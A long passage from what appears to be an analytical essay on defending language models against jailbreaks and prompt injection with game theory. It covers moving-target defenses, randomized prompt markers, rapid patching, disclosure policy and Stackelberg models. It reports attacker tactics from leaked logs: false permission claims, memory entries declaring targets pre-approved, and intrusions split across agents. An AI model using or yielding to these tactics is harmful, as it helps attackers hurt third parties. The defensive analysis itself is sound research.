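| 12 hours | 42% | 71% | 88% |
| 8 hours | 12.5% | 56% | 82.5% |

Changing the defense three times as often cuts the share of time it is vulnerable by 58 percentage points if no attacks survive a change, but by less than 12 points if 80% survive. The defender gains far more from making the configurations different than from changing them faster.

The 12.5% also depends on every search taking exactly 7 hours. If search times are random, with an exponential distribution and an average of 7 hours, some searches finish early and the 8-hour schedule leaves the system vulnerable about 40% of the time. Ten such attackers who search independently and share what they find would find an attack in 42 minutes on average, leaving the system vulnerable 91% of the time, even if no attack still works after a change.

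### Do attacks carry over between language models?

There is little direct evidence on when changing the defense over time helps. *Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) tried four jailbreak prompts on eight chatbots, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2. One prompt worked on three chatbots, two worked on one each, and one worked on none, so 5 of the 32 trials succeeded (16%). This is encouraging for a defender who switches between models, but the sample is tiny and the models are old.

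Their defense sends each question to all eight chatbots, filters out refusals and toxic answers, and picks one of the remaining answers at random. They report that this reduced attack success from 37.5% to 0%. The 37.5% is the share of chatbots that gave a harmful answer to the most effective prompt. Picking one of the eight at random without the filter would also have produced a harmful answer 37.5% of the time, so the filter accounts for the whole improvement.

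Adding a defense to a model can also make existing attacks less effective. In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks against undefended models, then reused them after adding a guard model that turns suspicious requests into instructions for a safer answer. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 29.4% to 8.4% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 43.4% to 6.2% on Llama 3 8B.

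These figures describe attacks that nobody revised after the change. In tests on Gemini models by Kurakin and colleagues, old attacks rarely worked on the recent models, but strategies saved from one scenario helped in later ones. This suggests that methods last longer than individual prompts. An attacker whose prompt stops working may need only a few minutes to adapt it. For the renewal calculation, a developer should therefore count an attack as surviving if the attacker can quickly repair it.

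### Changing the prompt

Changing the text or settings around a model takes far fewer resources than changing the model. In *FlexLLM*, Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) randomly vary the model's standing instructions and the settings that control the randomness of its word choices each time it runs. They tested five models of about 7 billion parameters against four kinds of jailbreak. In the best case, attack success fell from 74% to 0%, and on three of the five models the method beat all the alternatives they tried. Their attacker has no access to the target and prepares his prompts on a substitute model, so he can't respond to the defense.

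Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, randomize the markers that tell a model where the user's text begins and ends. An attacker who knows the markers can imitate them to make his own text look like part of the developer's instructions. The defense draws a pair of markers from a list for each request. If the list has *n* pairs and a wrong guess still works with average probability *q*, an attacker who knows the list succeeds with probability

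1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *q*.

With 100 pairs and *q* = 5%, the attacker's chance of success on each try is 5.95%. Most of this comes from *q*, so a longer list of pairs would barely lower it. If the tries are independent, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 12 tries.

The success rate of 1,200 prepared attacks ranged from 1.83% on GPT-3.5 to 8.17% on Llama 3. Wang and colleagues had refined the markers by testing them against 20 of the strongest attacks, but they didn't adapt the attacks to the markers.

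A fixed list has the same weakness as switching, because a marker that leaks in one answer will be used again. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) instead generates new markers for every request. On Llama 3.3 70B, this reduced the success rate of one attack from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate fell from 45% to 38%, which could be due to chance.

It isn't clear that using new markers caused the improvement on Llama. The attack was a fixed text that made no use of leaked markers, and no markers leaked during those runs. The new markers also had a different format, which may explain the result. Testing one fixed pair in the new format would settle the question. The case for new markers is stronger where leaks occur. One attack got the model to reveal markers from the fixed list 47% of the time and never got it to reveal new ones. Another got it to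 reveal both kinds every time, but each new marker works for only one request, so it is useless to the attacker afterward.

### Patching from a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how well a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only one example. Their most effective method has four steps:

1. The developer finds a successful jailbreak.
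2. A language model writes up to 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The developer trains an input filter on the imitations and on harmless requests.
4. She sets the filter's threshold so that it blocks about as many harmless requests as before.

They tested this with six kinds of jailbreak on three models, including GPT-4o. Given one example of each kind, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of unseen variants, such as the same trick with a different disguise, by a factor of more than 15. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. Training on the observed examples alone left an average success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% when the filter also had the imitations. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

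Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so they didn't test the new filter against an attacker who searches for a way around it. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the patching works might design attacks to exploit it.

The speed of patching matters as well. Suppose the attacker again needs 7 hours to find an attack, and the developer patches it *R* hours after he starts using it. If a share *s* of attacks survive each patch, the system is vulnerable for this share of the time:

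*R* / (*R* + (1 − *s*) × 7).

If no attacks survive, patching within 24 hours leaves the system vulnerable 77% of the time, and patching within 2 hours reduces this to 22%. If 80% survive, even patching within 2 hours leaves it vulnerable 59% of the time.

The share of time in control is a good measure for a server, which the defender can take back. It is less useful for a jailbreak, because an attacker who has copied dangerous instructions keeps them after the patch. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that rapid patching works best when an attacker needs the model's help for a long time, or when people try a jailbreak on minor requests before using it for something dangerous. If one answer is enough to cause great harm, patching after the attack is too late to prevent it.

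### Defenses that learn after release

Some newer systems automate parts of this process. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes one agent that checks prompts and another that checks responses. The system keeps updating the prompt checker's databases with jailbreaks and technical documents from the web. In *CAITLYN* (2026), a language model writes new defenses against prompt injection, and ordinary software checks each one before the system uses it. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) criticizes earlier defenses for staying fixed after release and proposes one that needs only a model's inputs and outputs.

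Attackers could also influence a defense that learns from the web. For example, they could post harmless phrases and claim they are jailbreaks, so that the system starts blocking ordinary users.

A defense that learns during training may still be fixed when people use it. Li and colleagues train their guard model in a loop of attacks and defenses but freeze it before the tests. The model can revise its instructions several times within one request, but it doesn't carry what it learns over to the next.

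The success rates given here for language-model defenses all come from attackers who could not search against the defense after it changed. They resemble the near-zero rates originally reported for most of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues later broke, so they are weak evidence of how often a best-responding attacker would succeed.

### What changes cost

A developer who changes the configuration every 8 hours needs 1,095 configurations a year. If each has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, such as blocking a common harmless request, she should expect about 11 a year. She can test each configuration more thoroughly, but then she has to start preparing it earlier. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) warns that moving-target defenses can make agents unstable and much less reliable. The survey found them in only 5.4% of the 92 papers whose defenses it analyzed, the smallest share of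 any defense type.

Changes that are quick to make may also disrupt fewer attacks. New markers take microseconds to generate, but an attack that doesn't depend on markers can survive the change. Retraining a model may disrupt more attacks, but a developer can't do it every 8 hours.

Patching avoids unnecessary changes, but it depends on the developer hearing about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who have both reported jailbreaks, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that reporting often fails. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete way to report a jailbreak. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply to a program and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security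 flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Google says such problems take long-term work to fix, so a disclosure program isn't the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this claim, though only for older models and attackers who don't adapt.

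Secrecy is a particular problem when attacks carry over between models. A researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement with one company may not be free to tell others about a jailbreak that also works on their models. Anthropic has since opened a program for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It requires no such agreement and lets researchers inform other companies, but it doesn't cover weapons. Companies may also have a legal reason to ignore reports, since a record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them for negligence.

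Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to receive reports, alert every affected company at once and give them a limited time to fix the problem before publication. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same center, but it will work only if the companies cooperate.

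When an attacker keeps a jailbreak to himself, better reporting won't reveal it. The developer has to detect its use through her own monitoring or change the defense without knowing whether anyone has broken it.

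## What if the attacker cannot see the defense or does not respond optimally?

Most of the calculations so far assume an attacker who sees the defense clearly and always picks the best reply to it. Real attackers may see only part of a defense or misread it, and they make mistakes. The defender may also be wrong about what they want. Whether she should plan for a weaker attacker depends on how much she would lose if she were wrong about him.

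### A slightly unreliable signal

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argues that a leader loses the whole benefit of moving first if there is even a slight chance that the follower misreads her move. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example, in which each player chooses between S and C.

| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
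| **Leader: S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays C, which gives her one more than S whatever the follower does. His best response is C, so she gets 4. If she commits to S and he sees it, he plays S and she gets 5.

Now suppose he sees her move correctly 99% of the time and sees the opposite move 1% of the time. If he is certain she played S but sees C, he will conclude that he misread it and play S anyway. She could then switch to C and get 6, so he shouldn't have been certain. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is for both to play C, with the follower ignoring what he sees.

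Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. Suppose the leader plays S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. When the follower sees C, the leader is as likely to have played S and been misread as to have played C, so he is indifferent between his two replies. If he answers C with S about 49% of the time, she is indifferent too, so neither gains by deviating. She gets 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. This game has such an equilibrium as long as the follower sees correctly at least 75% of the time. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger extended the reply to games with more players, for almost all payoffs, in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996).

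People in a laboratory behaved much more as van Damme and Hurkens predicted. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a similar game for five rounds, with a new opponent each time. When the signal was right 99% of the time, 19 of 20 leaders committed to S in the last round. When it was right 90% of the time, the number rose from 7 of 20 in the first round to 14 in the last. In a separate ten-round session with the same 90% signal, 9 of 11 leaders chose S in each of the last three rounds. Bagwell's argument assumes that followers trust their theory of the leader over what they see, but hardly any did. Followers who saw S replied with C in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to expect this.

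A similar problem arises when the follower must pay to observe the leader's move. If he already expects a certain move, he won't pay to confirm it, so the leader can change it unnoticed. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing removes the benefit of moving first, though the benefit returns if the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024) proves that in one kind of contest, the benefit can also survive if the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy.

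These arguments matter more for deterring attackers than for blocking them. A developer who promises to investigate suspicious accounts deters only people who believe her, and if they can't check, she may be tempted to skip the investigations to save money. A filter can block a request whether or not the user knew the filter was there.

### When the defender doesn't know who is watching

In games like the airport checkpoints, the defender can use the same plan whether or not the attacker is watching. For other games, Korzhyk and colleagues proposed making her uncertainty part of the game:

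1. Chance decides whether the attacker will observe the defender's probabilities. He does so with probability *p*.
2. The defender commits to her probabilities without knowing the result.
3. An attacker who has observed them chooses a best response. One who hasn't must rely on what he expects her to do.

Suppose the attacker sees the defense with probability *p*. If *p* is 1, this is the usual Stackelberg game, and if *p* is 0, both players in effect choose at once. For values between 0 and 1, the solution may differ from the solutions to both of those games. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gives an example of this where *p* is 99%.

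| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader: up** | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| **Leader: down** | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

If the follower always observes the leader's strategy, the leader should play up with probability 8/9. The follower then plays far left, and the leader gets about 9.1. Playing down with probability 8/9 works equally well, except that the follower then plays far right. If both move simultaneously, the leader plays up and down with equal probability and gets only 0.5.

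If the follower has a 99% chance of observing the leader's plan, she can't always choose "mostly up". A follower who hadn't observed her plan would expect "mostly up" and play far left. She would then do better with "mostly down", which gives her the same payoff if he observes her plan and a higher one if he doesn't. In the only equilibrium, she chooses between the two plans by tossing a fair coin, and the follower learns her choice only if he observes it. Her average payoff is still about 9.

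To solve such games, the researchers start with a few possible commitments, find an equilibrium of the game limited to those, and look for another commitment that would do better against the follower's strategy. They add it to the list and repeat until no other commitment does better. They proved that this takes a finite number of rounds.

A defender can make a rougher decision by comparing how much she would lose by each of two mistakes. In the earlier game with one guard and an attacker who strikes two of three targets, she loses 5 if she plans for an attacker who watches and he does. If he attacks without looking, as he would in the Nash equilibrium, that plan loses her 12.83 when she could have lost only 12.5. If she wrongly assumes that he isn't watching, she loses 12.5 instead of 5. Planning for a watchful attacker is therefore the cautious choice, and it lowers her expected loss if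 the chance that he is watching is more than about 4%.

Any part of the defender's plan that works only by being seen is wasted on an attacker who doesn't look. In the game with paired targets, the guard spends half the time on targets that the attacker doesn't want. If the attacker never looks, the defender leaves the other two targets open half the time without any benefit.

### Attackers who make mistakes

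Quantal response is a model of players who choose better actions more often, but not always. If *U*(*t*) is the attacker's expected payoff from target *t*, he attacks it with probability

*e*^(*λU*(*t*)) / (sum over all targets *k* of *e*^(*λU*(*k*))).

The number *λ* measures how closely the attacker follows his payoffs. When *λ* is zero, he picks targets at random, and as it grows, his choice approaches a best response.

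Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that people don't multiply payoffs by probabilities at all. They replaced the expected payoff with a subjective utility, a weighted sum of what the attacker sees:

*w*₁ × coverage + *w*₂ × reward + *w*₃ × penalty.

The weights estimated from the choices of 33 players were −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15, with *λ* set to 1. The two models give very different predictions in the following example.

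| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 40% | 20% |
| Reward if unguarded | 9 | 4 |
| Penalty if guarded | −1 | −1 |
| Expected payoff | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of attack: best response | 100% | 0% |
| Chance of attack: quantal response, *λ* = 0.76 | 82% | 18% |
| Chance of attack: subjective utility | 47% | 53% |

Subjective quantal response gives heavy coverage more weight than the expected payoff does, so the prize at target 1 no longer makes up for the extra risk. In a test on 100 sets of payoffs, its predictions fitted people's choices in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

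The researchers then used the model to place guards. Across their experiments, 547 people, most of them paid workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, played 11,102 rounds of an online game as the attacker. Each player saw the coverage and payoffs of every target and chose one to attack. There were usually eight targets and three guards. A comparison method called MATCH limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker makes a mistake, in proportion to how much the attacker loses by it. MATCH does this without predicting the attacker's behavior.

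| Attackers | Compared with | Behavioral model significantly better | Significantly worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | MATCH | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Security experts, 8 targets | MATCH | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Security experts, 8 targets | Perfect attacker assumed | 19 | 0 | 3 |

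Each row covers 22 sets of payoffs. The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The opponent in the last row was DOBSS, an algorithm for Bayesian Stackelberg games introduced in *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008). The experts were somewhat closer to perfect play than the online workers (estimated *λ* of 0.91 versus 0.77), but defenders who assumed perfect play still did worse against them in all 22 cases.

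These wins are probably larger than they would be on randomly chosen payoffs, because Nguyen and colleagues picked payoffs for which the competing methods produced different defenses. An improved version of MATCH that used the same behavioral model did nearly as well, with three significant wins and five significant losses.

People also had to choose a target without testing it first. An attacker who can test a filter repeatedly doesn't need to calculate well, because he can find attacks that work by trial and error.

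Attackers also make mistakes because they have seen too little of the defense. Pita and colleagues (2010) had 218 people play 2,960 games under four levels of observation. The defender earned the most with a method that allowed for attackers' imperfect choices and for anchoring, their tendency to stay too close to an initial guess about how the defender spreads her guards.

Planning for an attacker's mistakes can backfire if the attacker doesn't make them. For the guard with two targets, A worth 3 and B worth 1, the best plan against an attacker with *λ* = 1 is to guard A about 88% of the time instead of 75%.

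| Guard at A | Attacker with *λ* = 1 gains | Perfect attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 88% | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The defender saves 0.06 if she is right about the attacker and loses 0.13 more if she is wrong. Under the 75% plan, she loses 0.75 however the attacker chooses. This guarantee holds because the game is zero-sum. In other games, an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender as well as himself, for example if he strikes a target worth little to him but a great deal to her. She then has a stronger reason to model his mistakes.

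### Guessing what the attacker wants

Even an attacker who sees the defense and responds optimally is hard to predict if the defender doesn't know his payoffs. She can treat this as a Bayesian game and choose the single commitment with the best average result across the possible types of attacker. If she meets the same attacker repeatedly, she can instead try to learn his payoffs from his responses.

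In the first two-by-two game, the leader wanted to play a as often as she could without driving the follower from d to c. If she doesn't know his limit, she can test a 50% chance of a, then 25% or 75% depending on his reply, and keep halving the remaining range. Ten trials locate the limit to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But a follower who knows what she is doing can mislead her by switching to c whenever the chance of a exceeds 20%. She will then settle on 20%, which gives him 0.8 instead of 0.5 and her 2.2 instead of 2.5.

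In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) study this kind of deception with a ranger who can patrol only one of two areas. The poacher is equally likely to be type A, who values a successful raid at 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, or type B, who values a successful raid at 1 in either area. Both types lose 1 if caught. The ranger gains 1 for a catch in area 1 and 0.99 for a catch in area 2, and loses 1 for any successful raid.

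The ranger should patrol area 1 75% of the time against a type A attacker and 50% of the time against type B. She could tell them apart by patrolling area 1 60% of the time, since type A would then attack area 1 and type B would attack area 2. If type A pretends to be type B, he gets 0.8 less during this test, but the ranger then patrols both areas equally, and he gains 1 instead of 0 in every later period.

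| Ranger's approach | Her payoff against A | Against B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the type, and nobody lies | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Learns the type, and A imitates B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One Bayesian commitment for both types | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy designed to prevent lying | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

The policy in the last row uses almost the same patrols as the first, but the ranger guards area 1 just over half the time when she believes she faces type B. A real type B then prefers area 2. To pass as type B, type A would have to raid area 2 as well, which would leave him worse off, so he has no reason to lie. The ranger gives up almost nothing, but she has to depart from the usual rule that the attacker breaks ties in her favor.

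Gan and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get meaningfully close to the best such policy in every game. By contrast, *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that the follower can compute the most profitable false payoffs in polynomial time.

Honest data can mislead the leader too. In the two-by-two game, the leader can play action a up to 50% of the time before the follower switches from d to c. If she estimates this limit at 51%, she exceeds it, he switches, and she gets 0.51. If she estimates it at 40%, he stays with d and she gets 2.4, although her error is ten times as large. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a less accurate prediction can give the leader a higher payoff than a more accurate one, and trains predictors on her final payoff instead of on accuracy. Errors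 in carrying out or observing a plan raise the same problem, because a plan that leaves the attacker exactly indifferent has no margin for error. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* reports that earlier security-game strategies did poorly under such errors and offers a more robust method.

### What real attackers typed

In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published *Keep Going Bro, You've Got This*, an analysis of prompt logs that criminals and other hackers had accidentally left exposed. Talos found that most of them got past the safeguards of coding assistants just by saying they had permission. They claimed to own the target, or to be taking part in a hacking competition or a program that pays for reported flaws. Talos found none of the sophisticated encoding that researchers use in jailbreaks.

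One attacker wrote into the assistant's permanent memory that all targets were approved in advance, so he didn't have to repeat the claim. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus split each break-in among more than a dozen agents, gave none of them the whole plan, and described the steps in neutral words. Models sometimes refused or asked for proof of authorization. One model wrote the basic version of a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and only then began objecting repeatedly to the man building it. Another attacker, when refused, switched to a model without safeguards.

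The attackers' own security mistakes exposed the logs, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so careful attackers are probably underrepresented in the sample. The logs also come from computer security, where models have to help honest people with much the same work as attackers do.

The larger problem is that the simple methods in the logs are hard to interpret. If a false claim of permission works, a best-responding attacker has no reason to spend an hour on anything cleverer, so we can't tell from the logs what these attackers would do against a stronger safeguard. Some would give up, and others would change models or learn a better jailbreak. A developer who blocks only the methods in the logs would miss new ones, as would a spam filter trained only on past mail.

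### Typical and exceptional attackers

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) also found a wide range among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. About 69% had used Anthropic's model Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a compromised network. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

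The most dangerous attacker in the data ran a spying campaign against governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used a similar number of techniques, but this attacker had a system that let Claude carry out most stages of the attack by itself. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that Google's threat-intelligence group has found a criminal using an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and that the group believes AI helped develop the exploit.

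Whether a developer should plan for the typical attacker or the exceptional one depends on how many attackers adapt and how bad it is to miss a harmful message. For the earlier filter with a threshold of 5, 4 or 3, let *r* be the share of attackers who reword their messages to get past it, and let *w* be the number of blocked harmless messages that would be as bad as one missed harmful message. The total harm, measured in blocked harmless messages, is 60*rw* at a threshold of 5, 20 + 30*rw* at 4, and 60 at 3. The best threshold is therefore 5 if *rw* is below 2/3, 4 if it is between 2/3 and 4/3, and 3 if it is above 4/3.

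If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the defender can plan for the typical attacker until two-thirds of attackers adapt. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the strictest threshold is worthwhile once one attacker in 750 adapts.

Spam and petty fraud are close to the first case. The harm is spread over many attempts, so a filter that stops nine out of ten prevents most of it even if experts get through. Help with a biological weapon is close to the second, because one success could outweigh everything else. The safeguard has to hold against the most capable people likely to try, and against novices who get a working jailbreak from them. The share *r* can jump overnight if someone publishes a working jailbreak.

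Most computer crime falls between these cases, and a stricter filter there also blocks defenders. Anthropic blocks clearly harmful requests, such as requests to build ransomware, and sends riskier requests with legitimate uses through a program that verifies security professionals. Anyone can claim to have permission, so the claim is useful to the developer only if she checks it.

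## How have jailbreaks been modeled as leader-follower games?

Researchers who model jailbreaks as games disagree about who leads because they start at different points in the sequence of moves. First, a developer sets a budget, trains a model and releases it. A user then sends a prompt, reads the model's reply and tries again.

### One reply at a time

Han and Zhu (2025), in *A Dynamic Stackelberg Game Framework for Agentic AI Defense Against LLM Jailbreaking*, model a conversation as a zero-sum extensive-form game, which is a tree of possible moves. The attacker opens with a harmless prompt, a role-play or the first step of a longer plan. The model can accept the prompt, reject it or redirect the conversation. The players take turns for a fixed number of rounds, and both see everything said so far.

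| Outcome | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1 | −1 |
| Safe interaction | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak | −1 | 1 |

Han and Zhu solve the game backward from the last round. For each reply the defender could give in that round, they find the attacker's best follow-up, then choose the reply that leaves the defender best off. They use the result to evaluate the replies one round earlier, and repeat this until they reach the first round.

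This matters most for redirections. Suppose the attacker opens with the first step of a longer plan, and the model steers him to a safer topic. If the conversation ended there, both players would get 0. But the conversation continues, and the attacker can use the reply to choose his next prompt. If any follow-up leads to a jailbreak, he will pick it, so the redirection is worth −1 to the defender. A filter that judged each reply separately would allow the redirection, because nothing in it is harmful.

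The payoffs are also a problem, because blocking is the defender's best outcome and refusing a harmless prompt carries no penalty. She could get a payoff of 1 every time by rejecting everything, so she would never have a reason to redirect anyone. To model a useful assistant, the game needs a payoff for helping.

Real conversations have far too many branches to solve backward, so Han and Zhu propose a "Purple Agent", a defender that plays the attacker in order to find weak spots. It borrows a search method from robot motion planning:

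1. Start a tree with one harmless prompt.
2. Pick a random prompt, find the nearest one already in the tree, and create a new prompt a step closer to the random one.
3. Send the new prompt to the model. If it causes a jailbreak, put a defense there, such as a block.
4. If the reply is safe or a redirection, simulate several ways the attacker might continue. If any of them causes a jailbreak, defend the earlier prompt.
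5. Repeat until the search budget runs out.

A robot's planner can measure the distance between two positions, but it is much less clear what it means for one prompt to be "a step closer" to another. The algorithm assumes that both the distance and the step are already defined. Looking ahead would also require the agent to test 363 further prompts for every new one, if it considered three continuations at each of five steps.

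The 2025 version of the paper is a proposal. Its case study uses diagrams to explain how the agent would intercept a risky conversation, but reports no success rates and no comparison with an unprotected model.

### Who moves first in a conversation?

Han and Zhu call the defender the leader because each round in their game starts with the model's reply to an earlier prompt. But the attacker sends the first prompt. If each round were counted as starting with a prompt instead, the attacker would be the leader, and the moves and the solution would be the same.

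In this game, the defender commits to a single reply, which she can't take back once the attacker has read it. She doesn't commit to a policy for all prompts, because the solution requires each reply to be the best one available when she gives it. In a zero-sum game where both players see every move, announcing an optimal policy in advance would give her the same payoff as choosing the best reply each time.

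The developer's commitment can make a difference when the two sides' interests partly coincide. Suppose a user wants help testing a computer network. Getting the help raises his payoff by 3, and proving that he has permission lowers it by 1. The developer gains 2 from helping a user who has proved permission and 1 from helping one who hasn't, since some of those users will misuse the help.

| | Model helps | Model refuses |
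|---|---|---|
| **User proves permission** | 2, 2 | 0, −1 |
| **User just asks** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A model that picks the best reply to each request will help whether or not the user provides proof, because the developer gets 2 or 1 from helping and 0 from refusing. The user therefore doesn't provide proof, and the developer gets 1. If she commits to helping only users with proof, he provides it and she gets 2. Her policy works only if the model refuses users without proof, even though once a request arrives without proof, she would get 1 from helping and gets 0 from refusing.

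Either the defender or the attacker can correctly be modeled as the leader, because the defender sets a policy before the attacker writes a prompt, and the model replies afterward. A developer choosing what to release, as in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, should treat herself as the leader.

*MAGIC* starts the game later, with the attacker's prompt, which in effect makes it a Stackelberg game led by the attacker. The solution is a subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends, and the attacker picks prompts knowing this.

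The attacker also leads in *Automatic Dialectic Jailbreak*, an ICLR 2026 paper. Two language models hold a debate in which the attacker proposes a jailbreak strategy, the defender looks for its weaknesses, and the attacker uses the objections to build a stronger one. Each player has several objectives, and the paper proves that the game has a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can improve on one objective by changing strategy alone without doing worse on another. This definition doesn't depend on who leads, so "Stackelberg" describes the order of the debate more than the game's solution.

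| | Han and Zhu | *MAGIC* | *Automatic Dialectic Jailbreak* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Defender, in each round | Attacker | Attacker |
| **What the leader fixes first** | One reply | One prompt | A jailbreak strategy |
| **What the follower sees** | The whole conversation | The prompt | The proposed strategy |
| **Payoffs** | Zero-sum, with no cost for refusing | Nearly zero-sum, with a penalty for refusing harmless requests | Several objectives per player |
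| **Solution** | Best move at every point, found backward | Best reply to every prompt | Pareto–Nash equilibrium |
| **What the solution promises** | The best result the defender can get in a known tree | A safe reply to every prompt | A stable outcome of the debate, not a safe defender |

### How strong is a promise of safe replies?

*MAGIC* proves that if the defender always has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, then at equilibrium every reply she might give to any prompt is safe. The paper defines a safe reply as one that scores at least zero. A best reply scores at least as well as the fallback, so it is also safe. If she chooses at random among several replies, all of them must be best replies, so all of them are safe.

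An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, uses an ordinary Nash equilibrium. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) argues that this guarantees every reply is safe, because if some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker would send it every time and the defender would do better by refusing it. *MAGIC* objects that a Nash equilibrium guarantees safety only on average.

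The objection is correct if replies are random. Suppose the defender's best reply to prompt 1 is a refusal that scores 0.2. On prompt 2, she gives a good answer scoring 1 with 90% probability and a harmful one scoring −1 with 10% probability, for an average of 0.8. An attacker who wants to minimize her average score sends prompt 1. She then gains nothing by fixing prompt 2, because he never sends it, so neither player has a reason to change. But someone who wanted the harmful answer to prompt 2 would have a 65% chance of getting it within ten tries.

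A defender who commits to a policy in advance can leave the same weakness. Against this attacker, her best possible score is 0.2 whether or not she fixes her reply to prompt 2. Requiring her to give the best reply to every prompt removes the weakness, which is why the attacker-first model can provide a stronger guarantee.

The stronger promise is also harder to keep. No developer can check every prompt, and *MAGIC* concedes that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. It approximates the equilibrium by training two models in turn:

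1. The attacking model first learns from examples of rewritten requests, because an ordinary model often refuses to do the rewriting.
2. With the attacker frozen, the defender practices on rewritten versions of harmful and harmless requests. It gains reward for safe replies and loses reward for refusing harmless requests or answering harmful ones.
3. With the defender frozen, the attacker practices finding prompts that lower the defender's reward.
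4. The two training steps repeat.

The tests used small open models. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three rows are attack success rates.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | *MAGIC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of disguised harmful requests | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Most successful of five automated attacks | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| Multi-turn attack, if any of ten strategies works | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |
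| Harmless requests answered | 94.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% |

The method clearly helped, but the second and third rows show that training was far from the equilibrium in the theorem. An attacker with several strategies and several messages still succeeded on most harmful requests. The model looks nearly safe in the first row, but the same safety classifier supplied the training rewards and graded that test, so the 2.3% may partly reflect replies that suit the classifier.

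On another set of disguised requests, attacks succeeded less often when the defender had trained against a frozen attacker (12.7%) than under the full method, in which the attacker keeps learning (19.8%). The learning attacker mainly helped the defender avoid unnecessary refusals. The defender answered 94.5% of harmless requests with the full method and 81.2% with a frozen attacker. The larger Qwen2.5-14B became less helpful even with the full method, as its win rate in a comparison of general answers fell from 38% to 31%.

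*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* also trains an attacker and a defender together but drops the zero-sum assumption. A zero-sum game rewards the attacker for anything that lowers the defender's score, even a confusing prompt that gets a useless answer rather than a harmful one. The paper scores replies by comparing them in pairs and reports a defender that is more helpful and harder to attack.

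### Committing to a budget

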